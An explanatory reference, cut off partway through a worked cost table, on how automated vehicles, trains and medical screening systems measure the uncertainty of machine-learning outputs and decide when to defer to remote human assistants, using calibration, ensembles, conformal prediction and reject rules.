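# Keeping people in the safety loop of fully automated systems when machine-learning outputs are uncertain

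## Why fully automated systems still depend on people

A fully automated system carries out its task with nobody at the controls and nobody checking each decision before it takes effect. Examples include driverless taxis, driverless trains and medical screening programmes in which software clears some scans that no doctor will read. All of these systems keep people in their safety loop, the chain of sensing, deciding, acting and correcting that stops a hazard from becoming harm. People matter most when a machine-learning component, software that derives its behaviour from examples rather than written rules, produces an uncertain output. An output is uncertain when its chance of being wrong is too high, or too poorly known, for the system to act on it without further safeguards.

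### What "fully automated" means

For road vehicles, SAE International's standard *J3016* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to which parts of the "dynamic driving task" fall to the system and which to a person. This task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. At Level 3 the system does the whole task, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because the system also performs the fallback: if it cannot continue as planned, it reaches a stable and usually stopped state (the "minimal risk condition") by itself.

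A Level 4 system does this only within its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and situations its makers designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a city centre with a digital boundary around it. A Level 5 system has no such restriction. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the arrangement for a Level 4 passenger as "system drives, you ride".

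Driverless taxis are Level 4, which SAE classes as "high" rather than "full" automation. European law uses the word "full" more loosely. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, sets out how EU Regulation 2022/1426 deals with "fully automated vehicles". Article 2 of that regulation defines a "remote intervention operator" as a person outside the vehicle who may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator when it is safe to do so. The law therefore provides for human involvement even in vehicles it classes as fully automated. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international edition of SAE's standard, lists "autonomous", "self-driving" and "unmanned" as deprecated terms.

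The definition of Level 4 specifies who drives and who performs the fallback, but on a plain reading it does not limit how often the vehicle may get stuck. A car that stops safely at every set of roadworks and waits for advice would still qualify, even though it would be impractical as a taxi. The level does depend on the kind of help the vehicle needs. According to an interview in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a vehicle that needs a remote person to steer it past an obstacle counts as Level 3, while one that needs only instructions and then makes the manoeuvre on its own counts as Level 4.

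How much human help automated vehicles need in practice is not public. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot realistically handle every traffic situation a human driver can, and describes remote support as a bridging technology. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. All seven rely on such staff, but none would disclose how often the staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. It argues that heavy reliance on people would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy.

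The companies answer that safety does not depend on the help. Writing for the driverless-truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026) said in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This conflicts less with the senator's position than it seems to, because Aurora is describing what happens when help doesn't arrive, while the senator is concerned with how much of the service depends on it. Outsiders cannot judge that dependence without knowing how frequent the help is, and the evidence that the vehicles stay safe without it is mostly the companies' own word.

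### What people still do

People's most common job is responding to the system's requests for help. Shi and colleagues give the examples of a remote person classifying an object that the vehicle has detected but cannot identify, interpreting another road user's hand gesture, or authorising a manoeuvre that the system proposes. This is remote assistance, in which a person provides information or advice from a distance while the system stays in control. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the taxi company Waymo, describes a version in which staff respond to specific requests from the car, and the car's software may use or reject their advice. Most exchanges last seconds, and the assistant then returns to a pool and may help a different car next.

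Watching an automated system is a different job from responding to its requests for help. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes remote monitoring as real-time observation by someone who cannot take over the driving. A full supervisor has a heavier task, since the operating organisation (the company or public body that runs the system) expects that person to watch the running system continuously and step in. Waymo says its assistants do not do this. Someone who only responds to requests has no duty to notice trouble that the car has missed.

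A person can take over a vehicle remotely or on the spot. In its letter to the same senator, Tesla says that its staff may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, once it is at or below 2 mph, and may then drive it at no more than 10 mph. This remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. Where remote support fails, somebody has to go to the vehicle. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) calls this person the field operator, who drives the vehicle by hand until the automation can resume, or removes it if it is defective.

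Waymo keeps a separate team of senior assistants for emergencies. They respond to collisions, talk to the police and the passenger, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. Little of this work is driving, so better driving software would not by itself eliminate it.

People also have to repair automated systems, which for a learning system includes updating what it has learned. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee in the United States, describes what happens when a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads. People have to collect examples of it, retrain the perception software, adjust the planning software to behave suitably around it, and test the result. The committee calls this the outer loop, and in its Finding 3-3 treats it as a requirement for any system working in an open world, where new things turn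 up even inside the operating domain. The outer loop is too slow to help the first car that meets the new vehicle, so that car needs one of the quicker provisions.

The last group is the passengers, patients and passers-by whom the system affects. They have no duties in the safety loop, but the National Academies note that a passenger can cause harm by accidentally blocking a sensor or hitting a switch. Automation can also remove a safeguard that nobody had recorded as one. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, warn that autonomous equipment in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside. They reviewed 22 demonstration projects in fields from shipping to farming, and only one had used a method for studying the wider work system around the machine. That project was on software for the Welsh ambulance service.

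### Errors without a breakdown

In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues explain, from the viewpoint of the French rail safety authority, how machine learning differs from the software that has run safety-critical equipment for decades. Conventional safety software consists of rules that people wrote. If the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed, the software produces the expected result, so inspectors can work by checking the rules. A learned component also has rules, but they contain a great many parameters whose values come from training rather than from a designer. Its output can therefore be wrong even when all the code is correct.

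According to the National Academies, a learning component's specification is its set of training examples rather than a written document, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The component gives worse answers in rare situations than in common ones, because training lowers the average error. The people who label the examples also make mistakes. And the component may learn a pattern that works only in the training data. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

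Boucault and colleagues trace the error in a component that must recognise a "proceed" signal to three sources. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true boundary between "proceed" signals and everything else, the training examples may not cover every situation on the line, or the training may settle on parameter values that are not the best available. A component that was good enough at first can also get worse with no change to its code, because the sensor ages, someone fits a differently tinted windscreen in front of the camera, or the railway introduces a new housing for its signal lamps.

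Safety engineers distinguish faults from performance limits. A smoke alarm with a flat battery has a fault, while one that goes off over burnt toast has reached a performance limit, because it is working as intended but was not designed to tell burnt toast from a fire. Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 for cars, deal with faults and failures, whereas ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. Much of the usual protection against faults, such as a duplicate computer, helps little against a performance limit, because two identical copies of a component not trained on snow-covered stop signs will tend to miss the same sign.

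### Hidden facts and missing knowledge

A driver approaching a parked van cannot tell whether a child is standing behind it, and even thirty years of experience would not help, because the van blocks her view. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty, a term that also covers noise, such as the grain in a picture taken at dusk. If the same driver comes to an unfamiliar road sign abroad, she can see it clearly but does not know what it means. This is epistemic uncertainty, which she could resolve by looking up the sign in the local highway code.

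More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies suggest checking whether accuracy is still rising as developers add data; if it is, more data will help. For aleatoric uncertainty, developers can try better sensors or more careful labelling, but some will remain because a camera cannot see round a corner. The line between the two is not always clear, since a second camera on the other side of the van would show what the first cannot see.

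*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) distinguishes risk from epistemic uncertainty. With risk, the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known, so one can calculate an expected cost. With epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities themselves are partly or wholly unknown. The paper acknowledges that some decision theorists reject this distinction and hold that probability can express all uncertainty. Whoever is right about the theory, the distinction seems useful to safety engineers because a low risk estimate is unreliable when the model has seen very few similar examples.

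Whether a person can help depends on why the system is uncertain. A remote assistant who recognises a police officer's hand signal supplies information that the car lacked. But if a van blocks the view of the car's cameras, an assistant using those cameras can't see behind it either. The car then needs to slow down, wait, or move to where the view is better.

### Closing off the track

Some fully automated systems avoided most of these problems long before modern machine learning. Automatic metros have run since the 1980s, when the Port Island Line opened in Kobe and the VAL in Lille. Boucault and colleagues explain that these metros depend on a dedicated communication system between train and track, so both the train and the infrastructure need special equipment. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London,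 where physical controls keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs all movement. They say such railways have good safety records.

The new autonomous trains are meant to run on existing lines without modification, so they must read trackside signals put up for human drivers. A train may use a camera and a machine-learning component to do this. Cars on public roads and robots working beside people in factories face even more open surroundings. Although the metro is no better at perception than these machines, its builders designed the system so that it needs little.

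Changing the surroundings is therefore also a way to handle uncertainty, and in some ways the strongest. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a class of safety measures called inherently safe design, which excludes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. A barrier that keeps people off the track fits this description, because if no one can get onto the track, no detector has to classify a shape ahead as a person or something else. However, somebody must build and maintain the barrier along the whole line, which is not feasible for most roads.

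The boundary around a Level 4 taxi service is a weaker form of the same measure. The company picks streets, and perhaps weather, that suit its system instead of rebuilding the streets. This limits what the car will encounter but doesn't seal off its surroundings. The system also has to detect whether it is still inside its operating domain. Satellite positioning can show which street the car is on, but the National Academies observe that if a learned component detects fog, its output will sometimes be wrong too.

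### Hedging against doubt or reducing it

The National Academies conclude in Finding 3-1 of their study that machine-learning components have significant error rates, partly because sensing is incomplete (for example, when one object hides another) and partly because the methods are statistical by nature. According to Finding 3-2, decisions based on these components' outputs inherently involve uncertainty, so the system has to act to hedge against or reduce that uncertainty.

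These are an expert committee's judgements rather than measurements, and the committee gives no number for "significant". Better models will shrink the statistical part, but cameras still will not detect what is hidden behind a van, so the case for Finding 3-2 does not depend on how good the models were in 2025. Developers also accept a higher error rate than they could reach regardless of cost. The committee describes the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the errors that remain, and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the design. Keeping people in the safety loop is one way to handle them.

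The committee gives the example of a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down as it approaches, both as a precaution and to give the vision system a better view. At night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the vehicle should leave a very large margin around it. Traditional safety engineering tries to remove as much uncertainty as possible beforehand, but this vehicle has to keep managing uncertainty as it drives.

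How much an error matters depends on what the system does with the output. Boucault and colleagues imagine a train whose camera software classifies what lies ahead as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes hard for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed for smoke. Mistaking a rock for a tree therefore makes no difference to how the train responds, while mistaking a rock for smoke would make it accelerate into the rock.

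McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. An uncertain output arises in the understanding, and from there it passes through these steps:

1. The component attaches a measure of doubt to its answer. The measure is useful only with good calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and a separate novelty detector may raise an alarm at an unfamiliar input.
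2. A rule determines whether the system acts on the answer alone or passes the case to a person, which is called deferral.
3. While the case is open, the system slows, stops or takes some other cautious action.
4. A remote person receives the question and replies, and the system checks the reply against what it now senses. In some services a supervisor who is already watching steps in instead.
5. If many vehicles ask at once, the question waits until somebody is free.
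6. The operating organisation records the case, works out how safe the people and the machine are in combination, and feeds what was unfamiliar into the outer loop.

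## Measuring how uncertain a model's output is

An error rate describes a model as a whole and is a poor guide to any single output. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier's error as the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs in service. This figure is equivalent to the expected probability of failure on demand in the safety standard IEC 61508, so engineers can compare a learned component with a valve or a relay. But when a car detects an object in its lane, responding safely requires an uncertainty estimate for that one detection. A detector that is right 99% of the time over a year of driving may be right no more than half the time on dark shapes at dusk.

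### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each answer. Logits can be any size and can be negative, so other software can do little with them beyond picking the largest. A function called softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total.

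Suppose a camera system computes logits of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 0 for "road sign". Softmax turns these into 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. These look like probabilities, but softmax does not ensure that 86.7% of objects with these logits are pedestrians.

A neural network's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small network of an older design with a much deeper one on the same set of photographs. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy. This is probably because training penalises a network for giving the correct answer a low probability. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. In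 one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

### Calibration

If a model has good calibration, about 80 out of 100 outputs with a confidence of 80% are correct. In symbols, where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

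Nobody can check this for every possible value of *p*, so engineers sort outputs into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

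Here $n_m$ is the number of outputs in bin *m* and $n$ is the total. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 outputs of an imaginary pedestrian detector.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
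| 80–90% | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.845 | 0.775 | | 0.070 |

The ECE is 0.07, so the stated confidence is off by seven percentage points on average. The bottom bin of the table deserves more attention than that average, even though its gap is only 0.06. Its average confidence of 96% implies 20 errors among 500 outputs, but the detector made 50. If the car acts alone on outputs with confidence above 90%, it will make two and a half times as many mistakes as its designers expected.

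A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, either. If one patient in ten has a disease, a program that outputs "10%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the sick from the healthy.

The National Academies conclude in Finding 3-5 that learned components need to provide calibrated representations of their uncertainty, because decisions under uncertainty depend on them. This applies to more than class probabilities. For example, if a component predicts a set of places where a pedestrian could be heading and gives the set a probability of 0.99, the pedestrian should go to one of those places in 99% of such cases. For more complicated outputs, such as the shape and volume of a tumour, the National Academies found no general method for representing or calibrating uncertainty.

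### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for poor calibration is to divide all the logits by one number before applying softmax. Guo and colleagues call this temperature scaling. For logits $z_k$ and temperature $T$, the new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the camera system's 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A temperature below 1 sharpens them. With T = 0.5, "pedestrian" rises to 98.2%. The order of the answers never changes, so the model makes the same mistakes with different confidence. Developers find the best T using cases with known answers that they kept out of training.

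Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on one set of photographs, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. On a collection of news articles, where the ECE was already below 1%, the correction increased it very slightly.

Those tests drew the calibration cases and the test cases from the same source. The National Academies observe that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data must match conditions after deployment as closely as possible. Developers can also retune the temperature while the system is in service if the correct answers become available soon enough. A car that has predicted a pedestrian's path can compare the prediction with the actual path a few seconds later. Retuning helps much less in cancer screening, where a missed tumour may not be discovered for months or years.

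### Disagreement between networks

Even a well-calibrated 50% probability that a pedestrian will cross can have two different causes. The pedestrian may be half hidden by a van and as likely to turn back as to cross, which more training would not help the model predict. Or the model may have seen nothing like this object before. These are the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty described in the previous section, and a single probability does not distinguish between them.

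Ensembles help to separate them. An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train for the same task from different random starting values, so each learns somewhat different internal rules. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which treat the network's parameters as uncertain but need approximations that can make the uncertainty estimate less accurate. The aim was for networks to give high uncertainty on data far from their training examples.

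Suppose four networks each estimate the chance that an object is a pedestrian. If all four output 50%, this indicates that the picture is ambiguous. If two output 98% and two output 2%, the average is still 50%, but each output is close to certain and the two pairs conflict. Training data that covered a situation well should have pushed all four networks towards the same answer, so disagreement suggests that the data did not cover it well.

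Engineers can measure the networks' disagreement using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even two-way choice and 0 for a certain outcome. They calculate the entropy of the averaged probability and subtract the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the four networks at 50% and about 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits for the split group.

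Agreement among the four networks is weaker evidence that an output is right than disagreement is that it is uncertain. All four learned from the same examples, so they may have picked up the same false pattern, as when the system that told bears from dogs relied on snow, and they can then all be confidently wrong. Running four networks also takes roughly four times as much computing as running one, which matters in a car that has to process every camera frame on board.

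### Prediction sets with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It produces a prediction set, a set of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that it works with any trained model, including a badly calibrated one. For a 1% error target and 999 calibration cases, the steps are as follows:

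1. Set aside 999 cases that the model never saw in training and whose true answers are known.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did on it. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the cut-off. The general rule for *n* cases and error target *α* is to take the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.
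4. For a new case, work out the score that each possible answer would get, and include every answer that scores no worse than the cut-off.

If the 990th score is 0.95, the set includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 5%. For the camera system's object, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist" but not "road sign". The set usually has one answer for a clear picture and several for a murky one, so its size measures how uncertain the output is.

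This works because, when all 1,000 cases are ranked by score, a new case from the same source as the 999 old ones is equally likely to land at any rank. It therefore has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 990, and whenever it is, the true answer is in the set. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large or uninformative sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even scores made of random noise would meet the target, because the sets would be random selections of answers large enough to include the true one that often.

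The rule also sets a minimum amount of data. A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration cases, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores and the set has to include every possible output. A one-in-a-million target would need at least 999,999 cases. The method is therefore practical for error rates of a few per cent, but much less so for the very small failure rates that people usually want from safety equipment.

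### Average coverage and its gaps

In the literature on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of cases whose prediction set contains the true answer. (In the rest of this reference, it means the share of cases that a system decides alone.) The guarantee holds on average over all cases and all the calibration samples that developers might have drawn, so the error rate with their actual sample may be above or below the target. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the true error rate will fall between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of possible samples.

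Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured this effect on photographs with a 90% target and 1,000 calibration cases. Coverage averaged 90.1% over 1,000 random draws, but only 55% of the draws reached 90%. A slightly stricter cut-off raised that share to 90% and increased the average set from 1.8 answers to 2.0. Because this increase is small, a safety engineer should probably insist on the stricter cut-off.

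More seriously, a method can meet its average coverage target while doing badly on rare, hard cases if it does very well on common, easy ones. In a screening programme where fewer than 1% of people have cancer, software that marked every scan "clear" would meet a 99% target while missing every cancer.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used intensive-care records from 82 hospitals to predict which patients would die in hospital. Each model produced prediction sets meant to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients, and was tested on hospitals that had supplied none of its training or calibration data. With one model, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss most deaths and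 still come close to the 90% target overall.

Calibrating separately by predicted risk and by outcome raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients received a set containing both "survives" and "dies". Such a set is always correct, because it includes both possible outcomes, but it is useless as a decision, so a hospital would have to send all those cases to a doctor. This is not a failure of the method, which only revealed how many cases the model already could not decide alone.

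You and colleagues also found that results for a group of hospitals can hide errors at individual ones, because coverage that is too low at one hospital cancels coverage that is too high at another. Their own calibration method helped all three models less when they evaluated hospitals one at a time. A taxi company that operates in several cities has the same reason to check each city separately.

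### After conditions change

All these methods assume that future cases will resemble the calibration cases, which researchers have known for years is their weak point. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared many methods across several kinds of data and found that every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training conditions. Ensembles held up best on most measures, and fairly small ones were enough, but they too left a lot of room for improvement.

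In recent experiments, Long and colleagues measured how much coverage falls when test traffic differs from calibration traffic. They used recorded traffic to predict where vehicles would be six seconds later, and drew a circle around each predicted position that should contain the true one 90% of the time. Coverage was 90.1% when the calibration and test cases came from the same mixture of traffic, but fell to 66.9% when they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that were turning. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference to the prediction errors. The predictor was a simple formula that assumes constant speed and heading, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a modern learned predictor would perform. The results still suggest that a change of manoeuvre can matter more than a change of location, which is a problem for companies that define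 their operating domain mainly by a boundary on a map.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tests them on X-rays from another. The networks look for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The main performance measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

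| Task | Measure | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of vehicles after 6 seconds (Long and colleagues) | Coverage, 90% target | 0.901 | 0.669 (turning vehicles) |
| Labelling photographs (Long and colleagues) | Coverage, 90% target | 0.901 | 0.50 (heaviest image noise) |
| Collapsed lung, ResNet-50 network (Zhang and colleagues) | AUC | 0.914 | 0.836 (second hospital system) |
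| Collapsed lung, DenseNet-121 network (Zhang and colleagues) | AUC | 0.935 | 0.810 (second hospital system) |
| Fluid around the lung, ResNet-50 network (Zhang and colleagues) | AUC | 0.932 | 0.855 (second hospital system) |

The network that was better at detecting collapsed lungs in the first hospital's images did worse on images from elsewhere. Attention maps, which highlight the image regions that most influence an output, showed that it had concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident correct detections and in all 8 of its confident false alarms. It may have learned where collapsed lungs tended to appear in the first hospital's patients instead of what they look like, which could explain the worse results elsewhere. The first hospital's test set had only 202 images, however, so that hospital's figures for collapsed lungs are rough.

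Zhang and colleagues also applied temperatures fitted at the first hospital to the second. Both networks had been underconfident at the first hospital, so the fitted temperatures were below 1. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong, at any hospital. Average confidence on wrong answers at the second hospital therefore rose in all four combinations of network and condition, for example from 72% to 76%. More importantly, the correction brought no consistent benefit. The ECE for one network on fluid around the lung was 0.181 both before and after.

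Satellite images gave a similar result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE under moderately heavy cloud, which was 0.403 with it and 0.400 without it.

Developers can widen their prediction sets to allow for change. In the driving experiment, this restored coverage of turning vehicles to at least 90%, but increased the circle's radius from about 20 metres to between 30 and 37. Developers must also specify in advance how large a change to allow for, which they are unlikely to know. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes methods that adjust to different mixtures of 26 known domains. These methods met their target in every test environment, while the standard method missed it in some. This is promising for a service whose mix of familiar situations varies from day to day, but less so for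 situations outside the known domains.

### Detecting what is unfamiliar

A classifier's input may also show something that isn't among its possible answers. Softmax always divides 100% of the probability among those answers, so if a kangaroo crosses the road, a model whose only answers are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "road sign" will divide it among those three. A prediction set can't include "kangaroo" either.

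For this reason, the National Academies recommend giving each learned component its own novelty detector. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and the detector checks whether that list is far from the lists for the training examples.

The weakness is in the representation, because networks learn only the features that their training task requires. A network that learned to tell cars from lorries may have needed little more than size and outline, so it could give a lorry with its load hanging off the back nearly the same list of numbers as any other lorry. The detector would then detect nothing unusual. More varied training data helps, but no one can guarantee that it includes every way a future object might differ.

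An object detector can miss an obstacle completely, which leaves no output about it to calibrate. In a test case from *RailVQA* (2026), a bicycle lies across a railway track, and a detector built to find people and cars outputs "no objects" in twenty successive frames. The system attaches a warning that the detector often misses unusual obstacles, and a general vision-and-language model then finds the bicycle in the images. This shows that a second, broader model can catch such a miss, but it is one staged case without error rates, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

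### Detecting the edge of the operating domain

A system needs to check for both unfamiliar inputs and departures from its operating domain, because either can occur without the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a system well inside its operating domain can still meet inputs that its model handles badly, because the training data left gaps or the model learned poorly from it. The reverse can happen when a taxi crosses its permitted boundary onto a street that looks like all the others.

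Some limits on a model's input are easy to check. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, uses an example from a factory where software inspects photographs of welds. Experts there defined acceptable brightness, a rotation of no more than 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 millimetres. Ordinary measurements are enough to check much of that list. Fog, snow or a crowd spilling off the pavement are harder to check for and usually require a detector trained on examples.

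According to the National Academies, developers train a detector by trying to "surround" the operating domain with examples of all the ways of leaving it. They then set the detector's sensitivity so that it catches essentially every departure without too many false alarms. This is hard because each false alarm may stop a train or a taxi unnecessarily.

Some changes are too gradual for either detector to detect from a single image. A camera lens may get slightly hazier each month, or a hospital's patients may slowly get older. Engineers call this data drift and look for it by comparing large batches of recent inputs with the training data. Drift detection can show the operating organisation when to recalibrate or retrain the model, but it won't help a vehicle that has just encountered an unfamiliar object.

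### Why testing can't settle the detectors' error rates

Novelty detectors are hard to test because developers usually want to train the model on any examples of a novel object they collect, and then the object is no longer novel. They can instead leave some objects, such as electric scooters, out of training and measure how often the detector flags them. They can also vary known properties, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles. By repeating the test with more and more of these known novelties, they can extrapolate an error rate.

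That rate holds only if the novelties they thought of are representative of those still to come. The National Academies state in Finding 3-7 that the validity of learned components rests on assumptions of this kind, particularly for novelty and operating-domain detection, which nobody can check before deployment. Operating-domain detectors are somewhat easier to test, because designers know what they meant to exclude and independent teams can collect separate sets of examples. Their tests still miss any departure from the operating domain that no team imagined.

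An alarm from a novelty detector is useful evidence of trouble, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence of safety. The only way to find out how weak is to keep checking cases in service that raised no alarm.

### General-purpose models

Developers increasingly add general-purpose models to such systems, as in the railway example. These models can often handle objects outside a fixed list, but their answers can be wrong too, so developers also need to measure how uncertain those answers are. They can do this with conformal prediction.

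Long and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. The model's first choice was right 71.7% of the time. To include the correct answer 90% of the time, its prediction sets had to contain an average of 1.8 of the four options. But the calibration and test questions came from the same pool, and answering exam questions is a different task from recognising a bicycle on a railway line. A developer therefore has to measure a general-purpose model's uncertainty on the task it will be used for.

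### What a model should pass on

The rest of the system needs at least three things with every output. The first is a calibrated probability or a prediction set, and the conditions under which the developers calibrated it. A prediction set is often easier to use, because the planning software can check whether all the answers in it call for the same action, as when the set is "rock or tree" and the train brakes for both.

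The software should report a novelty flag separately from the probability. If it combined the two, a planner could not distinguish a familiar but blurred pedestrian from a kind of object that was not in the model's training data, and these cases may call for different kinds of help.

The output also needs a time stamp showing when the sensor captured the data. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 14 metres per second, so a well-calibrated 99% probability that the lane is clear may be out of date when the planner receives it, and even more so by the time a remote operator has looked at the image.

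## Deciding which cases the system handles alone and which go to a person

Whether a probability is high enough to act on depends on what happens if the output is wrong. A 1% chance of error hardly matters when the worst result is a needless stop, but it is far too high when a car might hit a child. The rule that determines when the system acts alone, refers a case to a person or holds back therefore has to take into account both the probability and the consequences.

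### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the simplest such rule. His paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) deals with a machine that may either name a character or reject it. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs *d*. If the machine's best answer has probability $p_{\max}$ of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$. The machine should therefore answer when

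$$1 - p_{\max} \le d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p_{\max} \ge 1 - d,$$

and reject the character otherwise.

The camera system in the previous section gave "pedestrian" a probability of 86.7%, so if a mistake counts as a loss of 1, answering alone has an expected loss of 0.133. The system should ask a person if asking counts as a loss of 0.1, but answer alone if asking counts as 0.2.

No other rule has a lower average penalty if the model's probabilities are correct, but an overconfident model's are not. The rule also assumes, unrealistically for a car on a public road, that all mistakes are equally serious and that every rejection carries the same penalty, no matter who receives the case or how well they handle it.

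### The stopped bus

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a stopped school bus and estimates the probability *p* that the bus is loading children with its warning signals on. The car can pass, stay stopped or ask a remote person to look at the camera images. The following costs are invented for illustration:

- Passing a bus that is loading children costs 1,000.
- Waiting behind a bus that is not loading costs 1.
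- Asking costs 0.2, which covers the person's time and the short delay.
- The person misses 2% of active signals, and the car then passes.

The expected loss is 1,000*p* for passing and 1 − *p* for staying stopped. For asking a person, it is 0.2 + 20*p*, which is 0.2 for asking plus *p* × 0.02 × 1,000 for the risk that the person misses an active signal.

| Chance that the bus is loading | Pass | Ask | Stay stopped | Cheapest choice |
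|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Pass |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | Ask |
| 1% | 10.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 | Ask |
| 10% | 100.00 | 2.20 | 0.90 | Stay stopped |
| 50% | 500.00 | 10.20 | 0.50 | Stay stopped |

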